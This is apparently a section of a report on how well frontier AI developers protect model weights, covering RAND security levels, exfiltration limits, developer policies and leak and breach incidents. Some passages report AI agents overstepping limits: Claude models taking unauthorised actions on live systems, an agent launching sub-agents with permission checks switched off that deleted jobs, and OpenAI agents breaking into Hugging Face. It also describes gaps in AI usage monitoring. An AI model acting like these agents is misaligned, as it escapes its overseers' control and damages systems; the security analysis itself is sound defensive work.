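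These limits are hard to combine with a popular product. A hundred gigabytes a year averages about 25,000 bits per second, or roughly 800 tokens a second if each token takes four bytes. That is enough for about 16 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Serving millions of customers would take a higher limit or a great many separately limited copies of the model. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about the measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

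The 18.5-day estimate also depends on the thief having to copy the whole file uncompressed. Research in 2026 found that compressing the weights can greatly shorten the time it takes to copy them out. RAND had already advised developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, the copying would take less than two days.

A delay helps only if the developer is looking for unusual traffic and is ready to act on it. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders used a software supplier's updates to enter more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. An attacker that patient could otherwise easily wait out an 18-day copy.

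### Who could still take the weights

The table below restates the levels in terms of control. It assumes that the attacker makes a serious attempt.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Who could still take the weights | How feasible RAND found it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below SL1 | None reliably | Almost anyone with some hacking skill | – |
| SL1 | Amateurs | A competent professional hacker, a crime syndicate, an insider or a state | Achievable with ordinary commercial products |
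| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A crime syndicate, an industrial spy, a disgruntled employee or a state | Achievable with current best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Many intelligence agencies and the hacking groups that states sponsor | Demanding, though most of RAND's urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | The few most capable states, if they make the theft a top priority | Costly to productivity, and may require changes to data centres |
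| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those states | Those same few states, occasionally | Not yet possible |

A developer at SL2 can set rules for how its customers use a model, but any crime syndicate willing to spend a million dollars has a realistic chance of stealing the model and using it without those rules. A developer at SL3 mainly has to worry about states.

Each security level lowers p, the chance of theft in the previous section's formula, for a different group of attackers. Moving from SL2 to SL3 mainly excludes criminals and insiders, few of whom could train a frontier model themselves. Moving from SL3 to SL4 mainly excludes states, some of which could train one anyway. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reaching SL3 if the greatest danger is that a small group will use the model as a weapon, but SL3 does much less to reduce the danger from a rival government.

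Each level is a judgement about what will probably happen, and RAND says its lists of measures are not a formal standard. Even if a developer is "likely" to stop each attack, repeated attempts can add up to a lot of risk. If a developer stops 95% of OC4 operations and faces ten of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The judgement is also least certain for the strongest attackers. RAND's experts disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects its scores understate the threat, because states keep their best methods secret and most of their operations never become public. A developer that claims one of the higher levels, or receives it in an outside rating, should therefore be able to show how its defences performed against skilled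 testers.

Attackers of the same rank also differ in ways that a single scale doesn't show. A company might keep out every foreign crime syndicate and still be open to theft by one of its own engineers. It would have some SL3 measures but would not be at SL3, because an attacker usually needs only one open route. The scale also covers little of the threat from a developer's own government. RAND mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and covert, and it warned that companies are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

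An attacker that could steal the weights may not try. An intelligence agency, for example, may have more important targets or fear the consequences of being caught. The chance of theft is the chance that an attacker tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, so a state with a 20% chance of trying and a 50% chance of success has a 10% chance of taking the weights. A security level mainly affects the chance of success, though strong defences may also discourage an attempt.

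### Why a level can erode

A developer's security level can fall even if the developer changes nothing, because each level refers to what attackers can do at the time. RAND scored how feasible each attack was in 2024, and marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very quickly: all five AI-specific attacks, deception of staff, and password cracking.

AI is one reason for such changes. The operational capacities are measured in people, time and money, and an AI system that can do skilled computer work replaces some of each. OC2 assumes one capable person working for several weeks, and OC3 assumes ten professionals working for several months. If AI agents let one person do the work of ten, an OC2 attacker gains much of the capacity of a crime syndicate. SL2 defences would then face more capable attackers than they were designed to stop. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy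 proposal, predicts that AI models will increasingly strengthen adversaries with few resources.

AI would not remove every difference between the categories. An amateur with excellent software still has no legal power over a telephone network, no agents to place inside a company and no access accumulated over decades. The gap is likely to narrow faster for attacks that are mainly computer work, such as finding software flaws, than for those that need people on site.

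Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and a frontier developer can use its newest model for this before anyone else has it. This helps most with software that the developer controls and can fix at once, and less with equipment from suppliers, which may take weeks to issue a fix. Machine learning systems are a particular weakness because they depend on very large collections of outside software. Nevo described this infrastructure as "shockingly insecure" even by the standards of other software.

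AI tools inside the company can also create new vulnerabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show employees material they have no permission to see. They were concerned about algorithmic insights, but an assistant that can change the code protecting the weights would also put the weights at risk.

As a developer grows, attackers have more places to target. A developer that opens a new data centre to serve more customers usually has to put a copy of the model there, along with new staff, suppliers and network connections. If each site has an independent 2% chance of theft per year, the annual risk is 2% with one site, about 10% with five and about 18% with ten, even if the developer's written security policy stays the same. Extra, less protected copies are one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, and the experts gave both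 classes of state attacker more than an 80% chance of exploiting them.

The models also become more valuable to steal. A state that would have spent $10 million to steal the weights of an early chatbot might spend far more on a model that could speed up its weapons research. The attack would then move from OC4 to OC5, and SL4 defences that were adequate for the first model would not be adequate for the second.

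## How well do leading developers protect their weights today?

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at about SL3 or slightly below. A company at that level can protect its weights from most criminals but not from a state that seriously tries to steal them. Most of the evidence comes from developers' promises and descriptions of their own defences, which outsiders can rarely check.

### The December 2026 ratings

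The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

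Other accounts of the story give slightly different ratings. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) puts the companies at SL3 or slightly below, whereas Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below SL3. SL3 is the first level meant to stop organised crime and insiders. A company that lacks a few of the SL3 measures may stop many of these attackers and still be open to one that finds the gap. Faisal's statement that the companies' defences are enough to stop cybercriminals therefore holds only if they are at SL3.

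Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reviewers without that access could miss a strong defence the company keeps secret or a weakness it has not disclosed, so the rating could be too high or too low. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

The finding about states is better supported than the exact level, at least for Anthropic, because the company wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from states using new chains of zero-day flaws. The public evidence about OpenAI is weaker and comes from the two unnamed people, Rosen, and that general statement by a competitor.

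Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that what AI companies spend on security doesn't match what they say about the risks. She thought they could do much more and should be required to. Her complaint fits the earlier formula, in which a company that bears only a small part of the loss from a theft spends too little to prevent it.

### Which attackers Anthropic promises to stop

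Anthropic's main standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers the standard covers: hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some of the company's employees, and state-sponsored campaigns that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a new kind of attack or by recruiting an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks from zero-day flaws.

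Anthropic said it left these attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In the formula's terms, L would be small if a state stole the weights. The standard was written to address the danger that a model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons. For that danger, the argument is plausible, because many states can already make such weapons without a model.

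The argument is harder to apply to Anthropic's later models. The company's tests of Mythos 5 before its 2026 release found a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document. A state's hackers could make good use of such a model. Yet in August 2026 the ASL-3 protections still had much the same scope, which did not cover targeted state attacks or sophisticated insiders.

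Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so they increasingly attract attackers too skilled for the company to stop reliably. And as Anthropic checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to use a model without restrictions.

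### The controls around the weights

The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights. The right-hand column gives the usual purpose of each.

| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Slow the copying of a large file and make it easier to notice |
| Two-party approval | Stop one employee from getting access to the weights alone |
| Binary allowlisting | Let company devices run only approved programs |
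| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password insufficient for logging in |
| Device authorisation | Turn away devices that the company does not recognise |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Keep sensitive files out of less protected storage |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Limit how long an intruder can use a hijacked session |
| Network segmentation | Stop an intruder in one part of the network from moving freely to others |
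| Central monitoring | Raise an alert about unusual activity |
| Network source policies | Refuse privileged operations from unapproved locations |

Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. It has good reason to, since a list of exceptions would help an attacker, but the exceptions largely determine how strong the controls are. In May 2025 the company said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some existed then.

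Several of these controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-party approval, resemble measures that RAND recommends for SL3. Under the approval system Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's agreement. The permission then expires automatically. At the time, 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it anticipated in its own standard.

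The bandwidth limits were less mature. Anthropic called them preliminary in 2025 and hoped they would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. It added that it might one day have to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, which RAND recommends for training and research at SL5.

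Anthropic tightened its defences again in 2026 after a series of incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards against hacking, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The company has since blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It has also expanded its monitoring and reduced standing access to the systems that contain model weights. Standing access lets an employee use a system at any time without a new request.

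This last change seems to have taken a long time to carry out. In October 2024, Anthropic had already listed removing persistent, high-privilege access to the weights among its planned ASL-3 measures (Anthropic, 2026). The list also included fake model weights as bait to reveal intruders who tried to open them.

### Who checks the defences

Outside firms have audited parts of Anthropic's security, and the company holds several common certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. It also hires specialists to attack its systems and report what they find. The certifications are useful evidence that a company follows its own security procedures, but they do not measure whether a crime syndicate with a million dollars could steal the weights. A skilled team's attempt to steal them would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish the results.

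Anthropic's policy also allows outside review of its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer with access to the unredacted report could judge the six caveats hidden from the public.

The reports seem fairly candid. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic had volunteered a lot of new information, some of which alarmed him. He came away slightly more positive about the company, assuming it had not silently left out the worst.

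A company that reports openly on its security can still miss a weakness. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, included a section on the security of its weights. Anthropic later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors had exploited a flaw in one of those platforms to use several models without authorisation, though they did not obtain the weights.

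The few tests and accidents that have become public suggest that detection is a weak point. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor internal use of its models. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says Anthropic has patched some of them.

This system watches what AI models do and is not the main guard on the weights. It could still matter in a theft, because an intruder might use the company's own AI agents to look for a way in. The system reads all of the traffic from some internal uses but only 0.2% of certain other requests in which a model uses tools. If each request has an independent 0.2% chance of review, the chance that the system reviews at least one of n requests is:

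1 − 0.998ⁿ

This comes to about 18% for a hundred requests and 86% for a thousand. The monitor would still have to recognise the request as harmful.

Anthropic's monitoring entirely missed one accident inside the company. An employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft on the same cluster might not have left such an obvious sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

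In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Three people with a commercial AI model have resources much closer to RAND's OC2 level than to a state's. The break-in shows that a small team could get through OpenAI's outer defences, but not that it could have taken the weights, which should be behind further defences.

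### Which insiders count

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed which insiders its ASL-3 standard covers. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people inside the company working for a state. The new version excludes all insiders working for a state, and all "sophisticated" insiders whoever they work for.

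Anthropic uses "sophisticated" to describe an insider's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. An engineer with routine access to those systems is therefore a sophisticated insider, even if the theft they plan is clumsy.

| Insider | Before the change | After the change |
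|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process weights, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access or can request it, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Working for a state | Covered, unless highly sophisticated | Excluded |

Anthropic called this a "minor revision", and it only amended a footnote. But the change excludes the people in the second row of the table, who are best placed to take the weights, including employees who want money or have a grievance. Anthropic no longer has to show that its defences would stop them before it says that it meets the standard, although two-party approval still applies to these employees. The company has said it will strengthen its protection against insiders as it prepares for higher levels.

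The change also means that a company could fully meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3, which does cover people who already have access. This is consistent with the December ratings but does not confirm them.

### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models largely on computers owned by other companies, including Amazon and Google, and weights can be no safer than the provider that hosts them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this to include teams at the companies that host Anthropic's weights. The essay argues that Anthropic probably could not stop these companies and is therefore probably violating its policy.

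The technical part of this argument is strong. Whoever operates a data centre can physically reach its machines, and RAND found in 2024 that the encryption built into AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access.

An Anthropic employee replied that the threat described in the essay was outside the policy's scope, and that the May 2025 change had made this clear. On this reading, a cloud worker who can access the machines running Claude has access to systems that process weights, and is therefore a sophisticated insider. Anthropic also doubted that executives at a cloud company would want to order such a theft, or would succeed if they tried. The critic disagreed on both points, but accepted that a broad definition of "insider" made the company's reading at least partly consistent.

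Parts of the standard support the critic. The standard lists corporate espionage teams separately from internal employees, and its footnote excluding sophisticated insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". A reader would not expect that footnote to cover another company's staff. The standard also makes outside hosts responsible for equivalent security, including protection against their own insiders. In Anthropic's favour, the definition depends on what a person can access and does not mention who employs them.

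Anthropic's reading is defensible, but it makes the promise much narrower than it looks, because it leaves out the corporate spies who would have the easiest access to the weights. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and earn money by hosting its models, so they would have a lot to lose from a theft, though Google also builds competing models and would have something to gain. A dishonest technician would not need any executive's support to attempt a theft.

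The dispute is about whether Anthropic has kept its word. Settling it would not change the chance of theft, because a cloud worker who can copy the weights is equally dangerous under either definition.

### What other developers promise

Other developers have made different kinds of promises, which are hard to compare. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does not use RAND's levels. It requires a "High" standard of security for models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help novices make biological weapons. If a model reaches the even more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt the model's development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough. In a June 2024 description of its research systems, OpenAI said that access to stored weights needed more than one person's approval, and that outgoing traffic could go only to predefined internet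 addresses.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended security of about SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These were only recommendations, and the 2026 framework lets Google judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers do.

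Under Meta's framework of February 2025, only a small number of experts may have access to a model that poses a critical risk, and the company would protect such a model against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition weakens the promise, because the strongest defences cost a business most. In its framework of August 2025, xAI states that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. This resembles the scope of ASL-3, but it is the company's own claim.

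The table shows these promises next to the reported ratings, with examples of weights each developer has published. Except for the ratings, the information comes from documents dated 2024 and 2025, and companies often revise their frameworks.

| Developer | Protection promised | Rating reported in December 2026 | Examples of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Against non-state attackers and untargeted state campaigns, but not insiders with access | At or just below SL3 | None |
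| OpenAI | A "High" standard of its own | At or just below SL3 | gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | About SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | Not covered | Gemma |
| Meta | Very limited access to the most dangerous models | Not covered | Llama |
| xAI | Against motivated non-state attackers | Not covered | Grok-1, Grok 2.5 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Irrelevant to weights already published | Not covered | R1, Qwen, Kimi K2 |

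Developers generally judge for themselves whether they have kept these promises. Some use outside auditors, who usually check only that the listed controls exist and work as described. A developer can therefore pass an audit and still be vulnerable to an attack that those controls don't address.

The leading Chinese developers, by contrast, publish the weights of many of their strongest models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, so the company's security does not limit who has it. Security still matters for models these companies have not released and for those they keep closed, such as the largest versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

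Published weights also affect how much other developers' security achieves. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, as being as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. This is the blogger's opinion, not a test result. If it were right, q in the formula would be close to 1 for Mythos 5, and even perfect security around its weights would keep little capability from a thief.

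## What has been taken from AI developers so far?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues found no documented case as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents described below is a confirmed case. However, people have leaked weights that a developer had shared with them, copied trade secrets, broken into developers' internal systems and used a restricted model without permission. Most of these incidents are only indirect evidence of how likely weight theft is, because an intruder in a company's network would still have to do much more to obtain its weights.

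### How far silence is evidence

The lack of a confirmed theft makes it less likely that one has happened. How much less depends on whether a theft would have become public. Let t be the chance, before considering the silence, that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and let r be the chance that such a theft would be public by now. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a theft has happened even though nobody has reported one:

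t(1 − r) / (1 − tr)

The table shows the result for two made-up starting values of t.

| Chance that a theft would be public (r) | Starting at t = 30% | Starting at t = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 18% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 28% | 4.5% |

The top row applies to a thief who publishes the weights or offers them for sale. Other people would soon notice, so the lack of reports is good evidence that this has not happened. The bottom row applies to an intelligence agency that runs the model in secret. The lack of reports lowers the chance of such a theft only from 30% to 28%, so anyone who thought it fairly likely beforehand should still think so.

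A developer that discovers a theft may also keep quiet about it. In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum for OpenAI's staff. The company told its employees and board that April, but not the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends (2024). It reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual with no ties to a government. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) recounts that the public found out in July 2024, about 15 months later, because two people spoke anonymously to *The New York Times*. A theft of weights would be a much bigger secret, but this case shows that an AI company can know about a serious intrusion for more than a year before the public does.

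### Weights that leaked

The best-known leak of weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download them through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the copies on people's own computers.

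Others built on the models within days. The programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training the smallest one to follow instructions. Some of this would have happened without the leak, because many academics had the weights legitimately, but the leak let people Meta had not approved do the same. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use them.

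Nobody had to break into a server to leak LLaMA, because Meta had sent the weights to many people and depended on all of them to keep the files private. If 500 people receive a file and each has an independent 1-in-200 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 92%. The LLaMA leak is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker could break into a well-guarded server, but it does show how quickly a developer can lose control of a model. Within days, Meta could no longer affect how many people could run it. No catastrophe followed, but LLaMA was weaker than the best models of its day, so this is poor evidence about the harm a leak of a current frontier model could do.

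The next well-known leak came from a customer of the French developer Mistral AI. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was compressed, which made it less precise than the original, and it carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer trace where a file came from. Mistral did not insist that the upload be removed, and hobbyists later adapted the model and combined it with others.

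Mistral had let a customer hold a copy of the weights. Most frontier developers avoid this, but they still depend on the staff of the outside data centres that run their models. Mistral's relaxed response was reasonable for an old model that it had trained from Meta's openly available Llama 2, but would have made little sense for a model that was dangerous in careless hands.

Neither leak is a theft in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because the weights came from people who had permission to hold them. The October 2022 break-in at NovelAI, a small company that sells an AI service for writing stories and making pictures, comes closer. An intruder got into the company's code repositories, and the weights of its image generator were soon circulating online. Hobbyists built other image models from them for years. NovelAI's model was specialised and far from the frontier, so the case does not contradict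 the finding about general-purpose AI. But it shows that an outsider can steal weights from a company with modest defences, and that a thief who publishes them is quickly noticed.

### Trade secrets and code

The clearest insider case involves designs from Google. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Justice Department, he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together to train a model. While still employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

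Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. They later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

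Ding's conviction is strong evidence that one employee can take valuable material from a leading AI company over many months, but weaker evidence that an employee could take model weights. He mostly took documents, which are so small that a limit on outgoing data would probably not have caught him, though it could catch someone copying two terabytes of weights. Many people also need to read design documents to do their jobs. Ding's lawyers argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. By comparison, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy a model's weights.

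Criminals have also stolen a developer's code to sell it. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for around $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The repositories held about five gigabytes of code for training, testing and delivering models. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mistral confirmed a breach linked to a contaminated software development kit (a set of tools for programmers) but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

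A leading model would not fit in five gigabytes. The two-terabyte model in the earlier examples is 400 times as large. But the sale still shows how stolen material can reach people who could not have stolen it themselves. The $25,000 asking price is a fortieth of the budget that RAND assumes for a single operation by a crime syndicate. If a syndicate sold a model's weights at a similar price, many more people could afford them than could steal them.

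Stolen files can also stay on the market. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that Mistral code on sale again in September 2026 looked a lot like what the group had taken in May, and that the company denied a new breach.

AI developers also lose material by accident. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that in March 2026 a packaging error led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. A mistake of this kind is less likely to expose weights. Anthropic regularly sends customers new versions of Claude Code but has no reason to send them a model's weights, and the weights file would be far too large to go unnoticed in an ordinary software update.

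### Break-ins to internal systems

The intruder in OpenAI's staff forum took details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the systems holding the code of its GPT models were unaffected, and that no training data or algorithms are thought to have been exposed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, was worried that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. A lone intruder's success is some evidence of what a state could do, but it doesn't show that the weights were poorly guarded, because a staff forum is meant to be open to most employees and a company can guard it lightly while guarding its weights well.

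In May 2026 a software supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust, compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees. The severity of such an attack depends on what the employees can access. If a developer keeps weights only on servers, as RAND's SL2 requires, an attacker who takes over a laptop should not get the weights from it, but may still be able to use the employee's accounts to get further into the developer's systems.

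Three researchers from Hacktron got from OpenAI's public help forum to the private repository that holds its core source code, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). They began on 23 July 2026 at the forum, where some OpenAI employees had logged in, and were able to move from there into employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool. One of those accounts was connected to the repository. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change, to prove they had access, and then stopped without reading the code.

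The team said the break-in took less than 72 hours, in a post quoted by CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after receiving the first report and later paid the researchers $6,500. The payment was about a quarter of what TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code. A bounty can attract honest researchers even if it is below the criminal price, but a gap that large gives a dishonest one a reason to look for a buyer instead.

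Being able to propose changes to the code is potentially more useful to a thief than being able to read a forum, though it is not the same as having access to the weights. A harmful change, if accepted, might weaken the software that guards the weights. A second person's review is meant to prevent this, but the researchers did not test whether OpenAI's reviewers would have noticed such a change.

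AI's role in the attack also matters for future attacks. Bradbury reports that the team first used Claude Opus 4.8, which found a flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which helped the team build a working attack overnight. The forum's security had not worsened, but anyone with an account could now use a better model.

Attackers can also target companies that run models for others. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026 and suffered another later that month. In the first, a financially motivated criminal group took billing information and login secrets. In the second, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and obtained datasets and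 "other AI-related data". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company notified customers affected by the second breach on 9 November.

The phrase "other AI-related data" could cover models that customers had adapted for their own use, or only test results and records of prompts. Any weights included would probably be versions of open-weight models, since Fireworks mainly runs those. The attackers reached one company's machines through another company's systems. For frontier developers, that route matters more than the data itself, because they also rely on outside computing providers.

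### From a break-in to a theft

An outsider who wants the weights has to get into the developer's network, reach the machines that hold the weights, and copy the file out before anyone stops the transfer. The chance of theft is therefore:

chance of entry × chance of reaching the weights after entry × chance of copying them out after reaching them

Suppose these chances are 80%, 10% and 25%, which makes the chance of theft 2%. If further break-ins convinced everyone that entry was certain, the chance of theft would rise only to 2.5%. If instead the chance of reaching the weights were 20%, the chance of theft would double to 4%.

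Reports of break-ins mostly show that intruders can get into a developer's systems, which was already known to be fairly easy, so they should raise an estimate of p only a little, and less with each new case. The later steps matter more, and the public knows almost nothing about them. An intruder who tried to reach the weights and failed would rarely say so, and a developer that stopped one would have reasons to keep its methods secret. Hacktron's break-in is the most informative of the OpenAI cases because the team reached the core source code, which is partway through the second step.

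The formula also helps explain why insiders are so dangerous. An employee who can already open the weights starts at the last step. In the example, that employee's chance of success is 25%, more than twelve times an outsider's. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu had an even easier task, because the developers had already given them or their employers a copy.

### Using a model without its weights

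Outsiders can sometimes use a restricted model while it stays on the developer's servers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 large technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. A few people in a private online chat were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's account in Fortune (2026). One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group worked out where to find the model partly by using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that provides AI training data.

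Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a group got access to Mythos through a system Anthropic reserves for outside vendors. Anthropic said it was investigating. According to Bloomberg, the members had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out.

This was unauthorised inference. The weights stayed with Anthropic, which could still cut the group off, so the case is poor evidence that outsiders could copy them. It does show that access rules for a dangerous model can fail on the first day, through a contractor rather than a skilled attack. Temporary access may be enough for some kinds of misuse. Someone looking for a flaw in one bank's software could get the model's help in a few days and would not need the weights afterwards.

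Distillation can also extract a model's capabilities without access to its weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026).

### How long it took companies to notice

Several of these incidents went on for a long time before the company found out. Google discovered most of Ding's uploads only in late December 2023, about 19 months after the first, according to the indictment. By then he had resigned, and Google had learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as head of his own start-up. The Mythos group kept its access until journalists wrote about it, and OpenAI learned of Hacktron's break-in from Hacktron.

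According to Fortune (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI also did not learn of this until a week later. Because the agents were its own, OpenAI was better placed to notice the break-in than it would be to notice a human thief.

A thief with a week could copy the same two-terabyte model at about 26 megabits per second, a speed many home internet connections reach. A developer that takes a week to notice an intruder therefore has to keep outgoing data well below that speed, or rely on the intruder never reaching the weights.

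## What does a thief gain that it could not get another way?

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and can use it without restrictions. But the thief may have other ways to get a similar capability, such as paying for the developer's service, imitating the model, stealing the methods behind it or downloading a free one. Theft does less harm when these substitutes are good (a high q in the earlier formula). In December 2026, the best free model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, so stealing one of those closed models mostly gives the thief a capability a few months early. Theft adds more if the developer has not released the model at all.

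### Unrestricted use

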